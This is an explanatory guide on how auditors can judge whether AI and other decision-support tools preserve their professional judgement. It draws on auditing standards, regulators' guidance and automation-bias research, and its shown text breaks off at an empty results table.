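# How to judge whether an audit decision-support tool preserves or undermines the auditor's judgement

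## What auditors decide and what decision-support tools do

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor examines them and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. Auditors increasingly use decision-support tools, which are software that gives them a flag, score, summary, recommendation or draft conclusion to use in making a judgement. Some of these tools are little more than calculators, while others read contracts, or carry out a series of audit steps and write up the result. Anyone who chooses, approves, uses or inspects such a tool needs to know whether the auditor still makes the decisions, and so first needs to know what those decisions are.

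### What an audit is for

Auditors in much of the world work from *International Standard on Auditing 200* (ISA 200), from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC). Under ISA 200, the purpose of an audit is to raise the confidence that users can place in financial statements. The auditor does this by giving an opinion on whether the statements follow the applicable accounting rules "in all material respects". An auditor who gives a clean opinion is not vouching for the company's future or its managers' skill.

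A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require, whether from fraud or error. It is material if one could reasonably expect it, alone or combined with others, to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. Auditors usually set a working threshold in money, but the nature of a misstatement matters as well as its size. For example, a small error that hides a breach of a loan condition may matter more to a lender than a larger error in travel expenses.

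Before signing, the auditor needs reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement. ISA 200 defines this as a high level of assurance, short of certainty, and ties it to audit risk: the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on accounts that are materially wrong. Audit risk depends on how likely a material misstatement was before the audit began, and on detection risk, the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it. Textbooks often write the relation as a product:

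audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

In a hypothetical example, an auditor who will tolerate audit risk of 5% must reduce detection risk to 10% if they assess the risk of material misstatement at 50%, but only to 25% if they assess it at 20%. Few auditors would defend such precise percentages, and ISA 200 describes audit risk only as "a function of" the risk of material misstatement and detection risk. But the arithmetic shows why a riskier item needs more evidence.

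Audit evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. Most of it is persuasive rather than conclusive, so the auditor has to decide when there is enough. This requires professional judgement, which means making reasoned decisions, based on training and experience, on matters the rules do not settle. ISA 200 requires auditors to apply this judgement throughout the audit, together with professional scepticism, which is a questioning mind and a critical assessment of audit evidence. Auditors draw conclusions about particular items from the evidence, then form their opinion from those conclusions. If they cannot get reasonable assurance, and a qualified opinion would not be enough to warn readers, they must decline to give an opinion or, where the law allows it, resign.

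Five bodies that write or enforce the rules come up repeatedly in what follows.

- The IAASB (International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board) writes the international auditing standards, ISA 200 among them.
- The IESBA (International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants) writes the international code of ethics, including the rules on an auditor's independence from the client.
- The PCAOB (Public Company Accounting Oversight Board) sets standards for audits of companies listed in the United States and inspects the firms; its general standard, AS 1000, which the Federal Register (2024) carries, covers much the same ground as ISA 200.
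- The FRC (Financial Reporting Council) issues the United Kingdom's versions of the international standards and inspects audits there.
- The NFRA (National Financial Reporting Authority) oversees the auditors of India's listed and other large companies.

### One judgement, from data to conclusion

In an invented example, a wholesaler sells tiles to builders on credit, and at year-end its customers owe it £10 million. Some will never pay, so the company has to deduct an allowance for the money it does not expect to collect. Its finance director groups the unpaid bills by how late they are and applies a loss rate to each group.

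| How late the bills are | Amount owed | Loss rate | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet due | £6,000,000 | 0.5% | £30,000 |
| 1 to 30 days | £2,000,000 | 2% | £40,000 |
| 31 to 90 days | £1,200,000 | 10% | £120,000 |
| Over 90 days | £800,000 | 40% | £320,000 |
| Total | £10,000,000 | | £510,000 |

The auditor has set materiality at £250,000 and must decide whether £510,000 is enough.

Much of the work is checking. The auditor confirms that the list of unpaid bills matches the ledger, traces some of the bills to delivery notes to see that the sales happened, and recalculates how overdue each bill is. Each of these checks has a right answer that anyone careful can find.

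The loss rates are harder to judge. The company based them on write-offs from three years when builders were busy. If the auditor thinks that 15% now fits the 31-to-90-day group better than 10%, the allowance should rise by £60,000. One housebuilder owes £500,000 of the £800,000 in the oldest group, and at the 40% rate the company expects to lose £200,000 on it. The finance director produces an email in which the housebuilder promises to pay in the spring. The auditor notices that it has paid nothing since the year-end and that the trade press reports it is laying off staff.

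Suppose the auditor expects 80% of that debt to be lost. The allowance is then £200,000 short, which is below materiality. If the expected loss is more than 90%, the shortfall on this one customer exceeds £250,000 and is material by itself. But even at 80%, applying the higher rate to the 31-to-90-day group brings the total shortfall to £260,000, which is also material because misstatements count in aggregate.

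Nobody can look up the right percentage, so the auditor has to decide how far to trust a promise from a debtor in trouble, whether to ask for the housebuilder's own accounts, and when to stop asking. If the auditor concludes that the allowance is too low, they ask management to raise it. If management refuses and the amount is material, the auditor changes the audit opinion. The auditor records the reasons in the working papers, which document the procedures performed, evidence obtained and conclusions reached.

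Estimates like this one have their own standard, ISA 540 (Revised). The Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants (ISCA) reported that the IAASB opened a survey in February 2026 on how well the standard works. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* reports that inspectors still find problems in the largest firms' audits in areas that need significant judgement and robust challenge, including provisions, revenue and impairment, which covers allowances for bad debts.

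### What the tools supply

Sorting tools by what they give the auditor is useful because two products with the same "AI-powered" label can differ considerably in how directly they contribute to the decision. A single product may also fall into several categories.

Checklists and sample-size aids supply a list of steps or a number. A checklist might remind the wholesaler's auditor to look at cash received after the year-end. A sample-size aid works out how many items to test. In monetary-unit sampling, a common method in which each pound of the balance has the same chance of selection, the basic formula for an auditor who expects to find no errors is

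sample size = confidence factor × value of the balance ÷ tolerable misstatement

Tolerable misstatement is the largest error the auditor could accept in an account balance. For an invented balance of £10 million, with a tolerable misstatement of £200,000 and a factor of 3.0 for 95% confidence, the auditor needs 150 selections. At 80% confidence, the factor is about 1.6 and the auditor needs 80. The calculation is mechanical, but the auditor chooses the confidence level, and choosing 80% instead of 95% nearly halves the number of selections.

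Anomaly-detection tools work through journal entries, the individual records by which amounts enter a company's ledger, and score each one for how unusual it looks. They use either fixed rules (flagging a round sum or a posting at midnight, for example) or patterns that a model has learned from data. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) puts anomaly detection in the same class of component as software that estimates provisions. For the wholesaler, a tool of this class might flag an entry that moved the housebuilder's debt into a younger group, or produce its own figure for the allowance. Similar tools match evidence automatically, pairing each bill with a delivery note and a bank receipt and listing any bills without a match. Such tools can cover every entry, whereas a person would test a sample, but the FRC cautions that the result for any single item may be less conclusive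 than traditional testing would give. Anomaly scores give auditors a reason to examine high-scoring entries but little proof that low-scoring ones are right.

Most document summaries come from large language models (LLMs), AI models that read and generate text using patterns learned in training. LLMs are the main form of generative AI in auditing. An auditor cannot tell from a summary alone what it leaves out. The FRC gives the example of a tool that checks contracts for leases and summarises the lease clauses. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract may never look for other obligations that need a provision. The output is correct in this case, so the FRC classifies the problem as misuse, separate from deficient outputs and faulty audit methodology.

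Draft conclusions come closer to the decision itself than anomaly scores, which affect where the auditor looks. Here the LLM does what the FRC calls reasoning and writing when it takes in the ageing table, the email and the payment history and produces a memo with the conclusion that the wholesaler's allowance is reasonable. The memo already has the form of the auditor's own judgement, including the reasons, so the auditor's task shifts from reaching a view to deciding whether to disagree with one.

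An agentic system is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and has some freedom to choose them. Typically one LLM acts as orchestrator. It interprets the goal, splits it into tasks, passes these to other components and combines the results. To test the wholesaler's allowance, such a system might fetch the ledger, recalculate the ageing, search the news for the largest debtors, open last year's working papers and then draft the memo. A human in the loop is a person who directs, authorises or reviews a system's actions or outputs while it runs. A control point is a defined moment at which an agentic system waits for that person. Between control points the system makes choices, such as which debtors to search for, that a junior auditor would once have made and could have explained.

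### What is in ordinary use in 2026

Checklists and sample-size aids have been standard in audits for decades. FRC inspectors found that transaction scoring and automated evidence matching were "increasingly common" in the audits they examined over the past year. This continues a trend that the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) had already described for automated tools in risk assessment and evidence gathering.

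It is harder to say how auditors use generative AI. In March 2026 the FRC wrote in a press release, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), that firms were adopting generative and agentic AI "at pace". Four months later its annual review reported only limited use of generative AI on the audits inspected, though some firms now use it to perform audit procedures and write documentation. Inspectors look at finished audits, which probably explains part of the difference. Older accounts make it fairly clear that firms are using generative AI for more audit work. When PCAOB staff interviewed firms for their *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024), the firms used it mainly for administrative and research work. Summarizing legal documents and accounting policies was a future possibility, and some firms barred generative AI from audit procedures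 altogether. A year later Deloitte was using AI to review board minutes and complex contracts, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality, says FRC* (2025).

Audit firms are mostly still testing agentic systems and the draft conclusions they produce. The Irish Times reported in 2026 that PwC had run several "parallel audits" to test AI without relying on it, and that KPMG had done the same with more than 100 agents on one listed company. EY claims to have gone further. The Paypers' *EY rolls out agentic AI in global and MENA audit practice* reports that the firm is deploying agents in a platform that covers 160,000 audit engagements, with support for all audit activities expected by 2028. These are EY's own figures, and agents did not necessarily do much of the audit in every engagement the platform covers. In July 2026, the FRC still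 expected agentic AI to emerge in audit "in the near future".

Smaller firms may be well behind. The law firm DAC Beachcroft thinks much of the wider market is waiting before it invests heavily. Headline surveys are a poor guide to how widely external auditors use AI. ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* cites a survey by the research company Gartner in which 93% of "audit leaders" used AI, but Gartner seems to mean heads of companies' internal audit departments, who do not sign opinions on the accounts. Someone opening a large UK firm's audit file in late 2026 should expect to find scores and automated matching, may well find text drafted by an LLM, and should ask directly whether agents were used.

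### Two tendencies and five questions

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output even when other information contradicts it or the output needs checking. The wholesaler's auditor would show this bias by accepting a drafted memo that calls the allowance adequate, even though the same file shows the housebuilder's missing payments.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. The same auditor would show it by dismissing a sound flag on the housebuilder that they would have considered if a colleague had raised it.

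Over-reliance is accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Neither error proves bias, since an auditor can weigh the evidence carefully and still be mistaken. In their literature review, *Auditor's Professional Judgement and the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence in External Auditing*, Tashkovski and Zdolšek (2026) treat as an open research question whether AI strengthens scepticism, by finding more anomalies and covering more evidence, or weakens it through automation bias. The answer may well differ between tools, which is a reason to assess each one with the same questions.

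1. What data did it use? A faultless calculation on an incomplete list of unpaid bills still gives the wrong allowance.
2. What else shaped the output? Built-in instructions, last year's papers or the client's own drafts may have steered it before the auditor saw anything. "Preparation context" is a convenient label for such material, though not a term from the standards.
3. Can the auditor trace its conclusion? There should be a path from "the allowance is reasonable" back to particular bills, payments and assumptions.
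4. Can the auditor really overrule it? An override is the auditor's rejection or change of a tool's output, which then determines what the audit does. If the auditor types in a higher loss rate and the tool's figure carries on into the final schedule, there has been no override.
5. Do decisions improve? The comparison that counts is between auditors working with the tool and similar auditors working without it, because a tool that is accurate by itself can still leave its users no better at spotting a bad debt.

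## What standards and regulators leave to the auditor

Auditing standards specify who is responsible for the result of an audit, but not which tasks software may perform. Since 2025, regulators in several countries have added advice on how the responsible person should treat a machine's output. That still leaves much for the firm adopting a tool to decide, starting with which parts of the work the tool may do.

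### Who answers for the audit

The explanatory text of ISA 200 describes professional judgement as exercised by someone whose training, knowledge and experience have prepared them for it. It also bars auditors from citing professional judgement to justify a decision that the facts and evidence do not support. An auditor who writes only that the tool rated a balance as low risk, and that they judged this acceptable, has not yet justified the decision.

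*International Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised)* (ISA 220) covers quality management for a single audit. Under the standard, the engagement partner leads the audit and is responsible for the work and the report. The partner can delegate tasks but not overall responsibility, and must be involved enough throughout to judge whether the team's significant judgements and conclusions are appropriate. The partner must also take responsibility for directing and supervising the team, review the working papers on significant judgements, and be satisfied that the team has enough evidence before dating the report.

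ISA 220 treats software as a resource, like the firm's people and methodology, and requires the partner to determine that the team has sufficient and appropriate resources. The duties to supervise and review apply to the work of the people on the team, so in practice a partner supervises the senior who ran the tool and reviews what the senior did with it. This works well for a sample-size calculator but less well for an agentic system, because the system may have made dozens of choices about what to look at, and perhaps nobody on the team can explain them to the partner.

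The PCAOB's rules have much the same effect. AS 1000, which took effect for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, requires due professional care, including scepticism. AS 1201, on supervision, makes the engagement partner responsible for the engagement and its performance. Reviewers must evaluate whether the team performed and documented the work, whether the procedures met their objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. How much supervision is needed depends on the company, the work assigned, the risk of misstatement, and the knowledge, skill and ability of the person doing the work. A partner usually knows that a trainee needs closer supervision on bad debts than a manager does, but can't know how closely to supervise the use of a new tool unless someone has tested it on similar work.

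When the FRC published its AI guidance in March 2026, it reminded firms and the individuals who sign their audit reports that their accountability for AI tools and for audit quality was unchanged.

### Which of these words bind

In the international standards, "shall" marks a requirement, and auditors must comply with every requirement relevant to the audit. Application material explains the requirements and gives examples. It imposes no duties of its own, though ISA 200 obliges auditors to understand it well enough to apply the requirements properly. The PCAOB's Rule 3101 sets three levels of obligation. "Must" is unconditional, while "should" is presumptively mandatory, so auditors who depart from it have to show that what they did instead met the same objective. "May" only obliges them to consider something.

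ISA 220 mentions automation bias only in its application material, not in its requirements. The material lists it with anchoring and confirmation bias among the unconscious biases that can impede scepticism. It suggests alerting the team to situations where they are especially vulnerable to bias, and bringing in more experienced people. According to a separate passage on technological resources, tools can help auditors find unusual trends and challenge management, but inappropriate use can lead auditors to rely too much on the output when making decisions. A firm's policies may also prohibit certain software, or require someone with specialist skills to evaluate its output.

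The binding duty is therefore to be sceptical, and the warning about automation bias explains what that duty involves. An inspector who finds that a team accepted a tool's conclusion without questioning it would probably have to describe the failure as a lack of scepticism or of sufficient evidence, because no requirement names automation bias.

The IAASB is preparing more guidance, which has less force than application material. Participants in its roundtables expect AI agents to coordinate more audit work and still regard human oversight as essential, according to *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (IAASB, 2026). According to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026), more than 240 people took part, and a key message was that the existing standards are a strong foundation but firms need practical help applying them. The IAASB published the first of four guides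 in November 2026. It covers what counts as an AI-enabled tool and how responsibilities are divided between the firm and the audit team, and it adds no requirements. The guide on how teams should use and oversee tools during an audit is due in 2027.

Even the basic terminology is unsettled. An IAASB project team is considering whether to replace the phrase "automated tools and techniques" and define the new term (IAASB, 2026, *Technology Catalog of Issues*).

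### The FRC's three risks

The FRC wrote its March 2026 guidance for the central teams that build AI tools and audit methodology within firms. The guidance sorts the risks to audit quality into three kinds.

Deficient output means that the tool's answer is faulty. The FRC gives the example of a tool prompted to evaluate a company's controls one at a time and then combine the results. The prompt doesn't cover weaknesses that several controls share, so the overall rating may be too favourable even if every individual rating is right. An LLM can also fabricate, omit or distort information, reason badly, or contradict itself. In an agentic system, small errors can grow as one component passes its work to the next. The orchestrating LLM may also drift from its goal, because it repeatedly compresses the original instruction to fit its limited working memory, changing the meaning a little each time.

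An auditor misuses output by drawing the wrong inference from a sound answer, as with the lease summary. An auditor might also treat the rating from an AI-enabled risk-assessment tool as a conclusion, when the firm intended it only to inform the auditor's own assessment.

Non-compliant methodology means that the tool works and the auditor follows the firm's instructions, but the instructions fall short of the standards. The FRC again gives the example of a tool that covers every item but may provide weaker evidence about each one. In an invented version, a firm's manual lets teams drop detailed testing of sales because software has read every contract. The software checks only for unusual terms, which does not show whether the company delivered the goods. A team could follow this manual perfectly and still perform an inadequate audit. The FRC does not require a new procedure to be as persuasive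 as the old one, provided that the methodology does not overstate how persuasive the new one is and the whole approach meets the standards.

These categories help direct a complaint to the right place, because a better model will not help an auditor who misunderstands a score, and training auditors will not fix a bad manual.

### Four ways to reduce deficient output

The FRC groups the mitigations for deficient output into four kinds.

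- System design and development includes splitting a large task into smaller ones, making the tool cite its sources, and adding fixed rules that reject impossible answers.
- Certification is the firm's internal process for approving a tool for a stated use, and normally includes testing its outputs on ordinary and awkward cases.
- Staff education and governance covers when people may use the tool, who may write its prompts, and what they know about its usual failures.
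- Human in the loop review and oversight puts a person in front of the results. The FRC uses "review" for checking final output and "oversight" for decisions at control points while an agentic system is running.

The main remedies for misuse are training, review by other team members, and outputs that come with an explanation. To prevent non-compliant methodology, the FRC wants the people who write the manual to work with the people who build the tool.

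A firm can rely more on some of the four mitigations and less on others. The FRC accepts that reviewers may do less if a tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it. If auditors write their own prompts, the firm learns less from central testing about what the tool will do, so reviewers may need to do more. The FRC also accepts that a firm may tolerate a higher risk of deficient output from a procedure that would otherwise reduce audit risk by much more than the alternatives.

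Some invented numbers show what this trade involves. Start from the earlier figures, with a 50% risk of material misstatement and ordinary procedures that leave detection risk at 10% and audit risk at 5%. An AI-enabled procedure misses only 4% when its output is good, and everything when its output is deficient. If 5% of outputs are deficient, then

detection risk = 5% + (95% × 4%) = 8.8%

and audit risk falls to 4.4%. If 10% are deficient, detection risk is 13.6% and audit risk rises to 6.8%. The AI procedure is better only while fewer than 6.25% of outputs are deficient.

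If reviewers catch and correct half the deficient outputs, the firm can tolerate a deficiency rate of 12.5%, twice the limit without review. But if the reviewers begin to trust the tool and stop catching anything, the limit falls back to 6.25%, and a firm that certified the tool at 10% has a worse audit than it had before. No firm knows these quantities so precisely, but any firm that scales back one safeguard because another is in place is assuming something about how people behave when they use the tool.

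### Did the FRC bury automation bias?

*How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), collects practitioners' reactions to the guidance. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, welcomed the mention of automation bias but was disappointed to find it "buried in just a single paragraph, on Page 35". He thought the coverage was tiny compared with the detail on process and compliance.

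The FRC raises automation bias in five places, not in a single paragraph as Clark says. The page he cites is about staff education. The FRC also mentions the bias as a reason an auditor might make a bad decision at a control point, as something reviewers should be aware of, as an element of proper oversight, and in the training for a worked example on summarising board minutes.

His larger complaint is better supported. All five mentions are brief. The FRC recommends that firms teach "strategies for avoiding it" but does not name any as such. It comes closest in the passage on review, where it suggests that a reviewer might form an independent view and compare the output against it, for example by reading the source document behind a summary or by identifying risks before accepting a tool's list. A firm could build a procedure on this concrete advice, but the FRC says only that a review "may"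 include it.

Clark also pointed out that most AI tools now used in audit are features added to existing products. An update can therefore give software that a firm approved for matching invoices the ability to draft conclusions. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, observed that smaller firms lack the specialist teams that the guidance assumes, and depend heavily on outside providers of technology and methodology. Even so, ICAEW's *Artificial intelligence in audit work* (2026) reports growing interest in AI among firms that do not audit listed companies or other public interest entities, and potential for better audits if these firms keep safeguards such as a human in the loop.

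### India, Australia and the United States

India's regulator, NFRA, goes furthest in telling auditors what to avoid. Its staff paper *General Principles for Technology Adoption in Audit* (July 2026) states that the auditor remains responsible for the opinion however sophisticated the tool, and cannot use technology to "explain away an inappropriate conclusion". It warns that people may challenge fluent, well-presented output less than they would a colleague's work. Among other things, it tells auditors not to accept a tool's "low risk" classifications without periodically testing them, and not to let efficiency gains reduce the time for review and challenge.

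The NFRA staff also distinguish how thoroughly a firm should validate a tool from how well an auditor should understand a particular output. They give a translation aid as an example of a tool that needs relatively little validation. But suppose a £500,000 bad-debt decision depended on a single letter that the aid had translated. The auditor would have good reason to check that translation carefully, even though the tool is low-risk in general.

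The paper also treats indiscriminate reliance on machine output as a possible ethical failure, because the auditor may not have exercised due care. The paper itself is not binding. Its disclaimer describes it as staff material, not a policy, a standard or a statement by the authority, although Business Standard's *AI cannot replace auditor judgement, flags automation bias in audits* reported its contents as the authority's position. However, the paper presents its principles as restatements of duties that are already binding under Indian auditing standards.

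Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) gives briefer guidance in *Impact of AI on Auditors* (2025). Its definition of an AI audit tool includes software that makes "judgements" or "recommendations" (the inverted commas are the board's) for the auditor to consider. The board states that such tools are no substitute for human judgement and wants the audit partner and firm specialists to review their design, use, results and conclusions. It also suggests running a new tool in parallel with other procedures in its first year. The plainest warning against over-reliance appears in a passage about AI that audited companies use. For the auditor's own tools, the board asks firms to train people to know the tools' limitations and avoid automation bias. The board labels this page, too, as non-authoritative.

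The PCAOB has done more on data analysis than on AI-drafted conclusions. In June 2024, the board adopted amendments on the evidence auditors get from analysing electronic information with software, drawing on its staff's research project on data and technology. The staff reported on their outreach about generative AI the following month. A working group later recommended that the board give guidance on AI, promote structured data, build its capacity for innovation and encourage technology literacy. None of these sets out how an auditor should review a conclusion drafted by AI.

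In remarks at the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), one board member, speaking personally, argued that uncertainty about the standards might push firms back to less effective manual methods. They wanted principles-based guidance on model validation, documentation and quality control. The worry is reasonable, though clearer rules could also discourage firms from using these tools if the required checks cost more than the tools save.

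The board has since asked for public comment, and board member George Botic invited views on updating audit standards as AI use grows, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). On 1 October, Hagy (2026) reported in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* that the board had revised its standard-setting and research agendas after the comment period. The board's chair, Jim Logothetis, believes AI can do only part of an auditor's job, according to Hood (2026) in *PCAOB's Logothetis*.

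In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs issued a practice aid for audits of American companies outside the PCAOB's remit. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports the institute's warning that AI can distort evidence and judgements unless firms strengthen their controls, supervision and scepticism.

Regulators in all these countries agree that a person remains responsible for the audit. This is of limited help in choosing a tool, because the partner is equally responsible whether software fetched some invoices or wrote every conclusion.

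### A scale of delegation

Human-factors research in other fields offers a way to describe the difference. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides the work that can be automated into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each function can be automated to a different degree. For decisions, the paper uses a ten-level scale, with no help from the computer at the lowest level. At successive levels near the middle, the computer suggests one option, carries out that option if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At the highest level, it decides and acts without involving the person.

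They proposed judging a design first by its effects on its users, including their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The next criteria were the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. Under this approach, it can make sense to automate information gathering heavily while leaving a high-stakes decision mostly to a person.

Six steps adapt the idea to auditing. The examples in the table are invented and use the tile wholesaler.

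| Step | What the tool does | What the auditor still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collects the ledger, the emails and the payment records | Whether these are the right records, and all of them |
| Flag | Marks the housebuilder's debt as unusual | Whether the flag matters, and what to do about unflagged debts |
| Score | Rates the housebuilder's risk of non-payment at 82 out of 100 | What a score of 82 means for the work |
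| Recommend | Suggests an 80% loss rate for the debt | Whether to accept, change or reject the rate |
| Conclude | Drafts a memo that finds the £510,000 allowance adequate | Whether the whole argument is right |
| Act | Marks the test as complete and moves on to the next balance | Whether to reopen it |

Gathering corresponds to acquiring information, while flagging and scoring correspond to analysis. Recommending and concluding both correspond to selecting a decision, but they are separate steps because a recommended loss rate still leaves the auditor to work out whether the allowance is adequate, whereas a drafted conclusion already states whether it is.

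The steps describe how much of the decision a tool supplies, not how risky it is. A gathering tool that misses half the ledger can do more damage than a well-tested tool that recommends loss rates. But with tools further down the table, the auditor has fewer reasons to look at the underlying records during ordinary work, and any checking increasingly depends on deliberate effort.

### How a score becomes a decision

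A typical risk-assessment tool gathers data, flags unusual items and scores each balance. It is designed to leave the next step to the auditor, who considers the score alongside what they know about the company and decides how risky the balance is.

The score's effect in use depends on everything connected to it. In an invented example, a tool rates the wholesaler's unpaid customer bills as moderate risk because customers paid reliably in the three years of data behind the rating. The firm's planning form fills in "moderate" automatically. Under the firm's methodology, a moderate rating requires 80 selections and a high rating requires 150. The senior sees nothing obviously wrong and moves on. The manager checks that the form is complete and matches the tool's rating. The partner then reads a tidy risk assessment, with reasons attached, that two people have already approved.

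All three have performed a review without asking whether builders are running out of money. The senior could have accepted the rating with no effort, but raising it would have meant writing an explanation and adding 70 selections to a tight budget. The tool only produced a score, but the form and the methodology turned that score into an audit decision.

One way to place a tool on the scale is to ask what would happen if its output changed and nobody looked. If the sample size would change too, the combined system is acting, even if the vendor describes it differently. Removing the automatic entry from the planning form would move the system back towards scoring, because the auditor would have to choose a rating.

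Sometimes a firm delegates in this way on purpose. In the FRC's worked example on reviewing contracts, every contract that scores above a threshold goes into the sample, and the auditor checks only whether the result fits their understanding of the company. Specialists at the firm's centre have already exercised judgement by choosing the threshold and weighting the indicators of risk, but they did so without considering this particular company. The engagement partner, who remains responsible for the audit, needs to know that using the tool means adopting the specialists' judgement.

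### How much thinking makes a review

No standard or guidance discussed here specifies how much independent thought a review needs. ISA 220 requires "sufficient" involvement from the partner, and AS 1201 lists factors that affect the extent of supervision. The FRC leaves the nature and extent of review to professional judgement, based on the risks that remain after other safeguards and the harm an undetected error would do. The AUASB wants auditors to test-check outputs for accuracy but does not suggest how many to check. The NFRA staff warn against reducing the time for challenge but set no minimum.

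As a result, two auditors could review the same drafted memo very differently and both claim to comply. One reads it for ten minutes, finds it coherent and signs. The other estimates the allowance before opening the memo, compares that estimate with the memo's figure and investigates the difference. An inspector may well think the first review inadequate, but would have to argue that from general words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate".

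Standard-setters have good reasons not to specify how much an auditor must check a tool. The same standards cover a bank with millions of loans and a family company with forty customers, and a fixed number of minutes or items per review would suit neither. Auditors could also satisfy such a rule without thinking. But leaving the amount to professional judgement means that auditors decide how much to check a tool when they are under pressure to save time with it and it may already have influenced their view of the risk.

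A firm can narrow the gap by writing down, for each tool and each use, what the auditor may not delegate. For example, an instruction for the wholesaler's unpaid bills might read: "The tool may gather records, flag customers and score them, but it may not fill in the risk rating. Before opening the scores, the auditor records their own rating and the two facts that most support it. If the scores point to a different rating, the auditor investigates and explains the difference. The manager reads the evidence on the three largest overdue customers, whatever their scores." The standards don't require these particular steps, and another firm might reasonably choose others. With such an instruction on file, an inspector could check whether the auditor recorded a rating before seeing the scores, and a partner could see whether anyone had looked at the housebuilder.

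## How auditors rely too much or too little on tools

Recording a rating before opening a tool's scores takes time and is worth doing only if the scores would otherwise change the auditor's decision. Psychologists began measuring such effects in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and accounting researchers have since run related experiments on practising auditors. Participants relied on machines too much in some conditions and too little in others.

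### Following the machine in a cockpit

Much of the research on automation bias goes back to *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. In *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Aviation Today took their results as a warning about modern cockpit design. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

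Eighty undergraduates flew a simple flight simulator on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while also pressing a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. They knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

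An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine didn't report it. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44, or about 41%. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, but her means imply 59%.) A commission error is following a machine's wrong instruction, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. The aided students did this on an average of 3.92 of six occasions, and only one of them never did it.

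Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the others, because they did much better on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly. Given these averages, the aid does more harm than good if a mistake on an event it got wrong is more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on any other event. It could easily be that serious in an audit, where one overlooked bad debt can matter more than a dozen unmatched delivery notes.

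Most of the students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. So an auditor who says that AI makes mistakes may still accept a particular mistake.

People can make this error by not looking at the other evidence, by looking at it and deciding that the tool must be right, or by looking without taking in what they see. The auditor of the invented tile wholesaler could leave the housebuilder's payment history unopened, read it but trust the drafted memo anyway, or scroll past the empty column where the payments should be. The working papers might look the same in each case.

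Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on overreliance on automation in 2010 and concluded that attention explains much of the problem. People check an automated task less when other tasks compete for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found this effect in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

### Working backwards through a sampling aid

Audit researchers had earlier studied reliance on much simpler tools. In *An Investigation of the Influence of a Nonstatistical Decision Aid on Auditor Sample Size Decisions* (1990), Steven Kachelmeier and William Messier examined the problem of auditors who work backwards, choosing inputs that produce the sample size they already want.

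This is easy to do. The earlier invented sampling example required 150 selections, but if the team only has time for 100, the auditor can get that number by raising tolerable misstatement from £200,000 to £300,000. The arithmetic is correct, and the working papers contain a calculation that seems to justify the smaller sample.

The auditor has made the decision based on the budget and used the tool to support it. This is neither over-reliance nor under-reliance in the usual sense, because the tool's output is right for the inputs it received.

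Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, argue that research on these older aids does not apply to AI, because an AI system simulates human judgement and produces evidence that auditors are expected to use. That is a fair reason not to apply the old results on how far auditors follow an aid. It is a less convincing reason to set aside the results on working backwards from a desired conclusion, because an auditor can do the same with an LLM by rephrasing a request until the draft memo describes the allowance as reasonable. An inspector who sees only the last draft could not tell that this had happened.

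### When the machine contradicts the client

Commerford and colleagues also ran the most detailed experiment described here on auditors and AI. The figures below come from the working-paper version of the study.

The participants were 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms (the Big 4), with about four years' experience on average. Each played the auditor in charge of a bank's audit and had to assess its allowance for loan losses. Prices had risen since the property securing the loans was last appraised, so both the bank and the audit firm raised the old values, but the bank raised them more. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The bank's managers were confident in their method and preferred not to adjust.

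All the seniors saw the same evidence, but some read that the audit firm's valuation specialists had produced it and others read that the firm's own AI system, Amadeus, had. Both descriptions presented the source as reasonably accurate and approved by the firm.

The researchers also varied how structured the bank's own method was. In the less structured version, loan officers and credit analysts used judgement to update the property values, drawing on sources such as brokers' opinions and comparable sales. In the more structured version, the bank applied monthly figures from published price indices to every loan. The bank had chosen those indices, and replacing one could have changed the allowance materially, so the second method is less objective than it looks.

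The seniors then proposed an adjustment to the accounts. These were the averages.

| Source of the audit firm's evidence | Bank's method less structured | Bank's method more structured |
|---|---|---|
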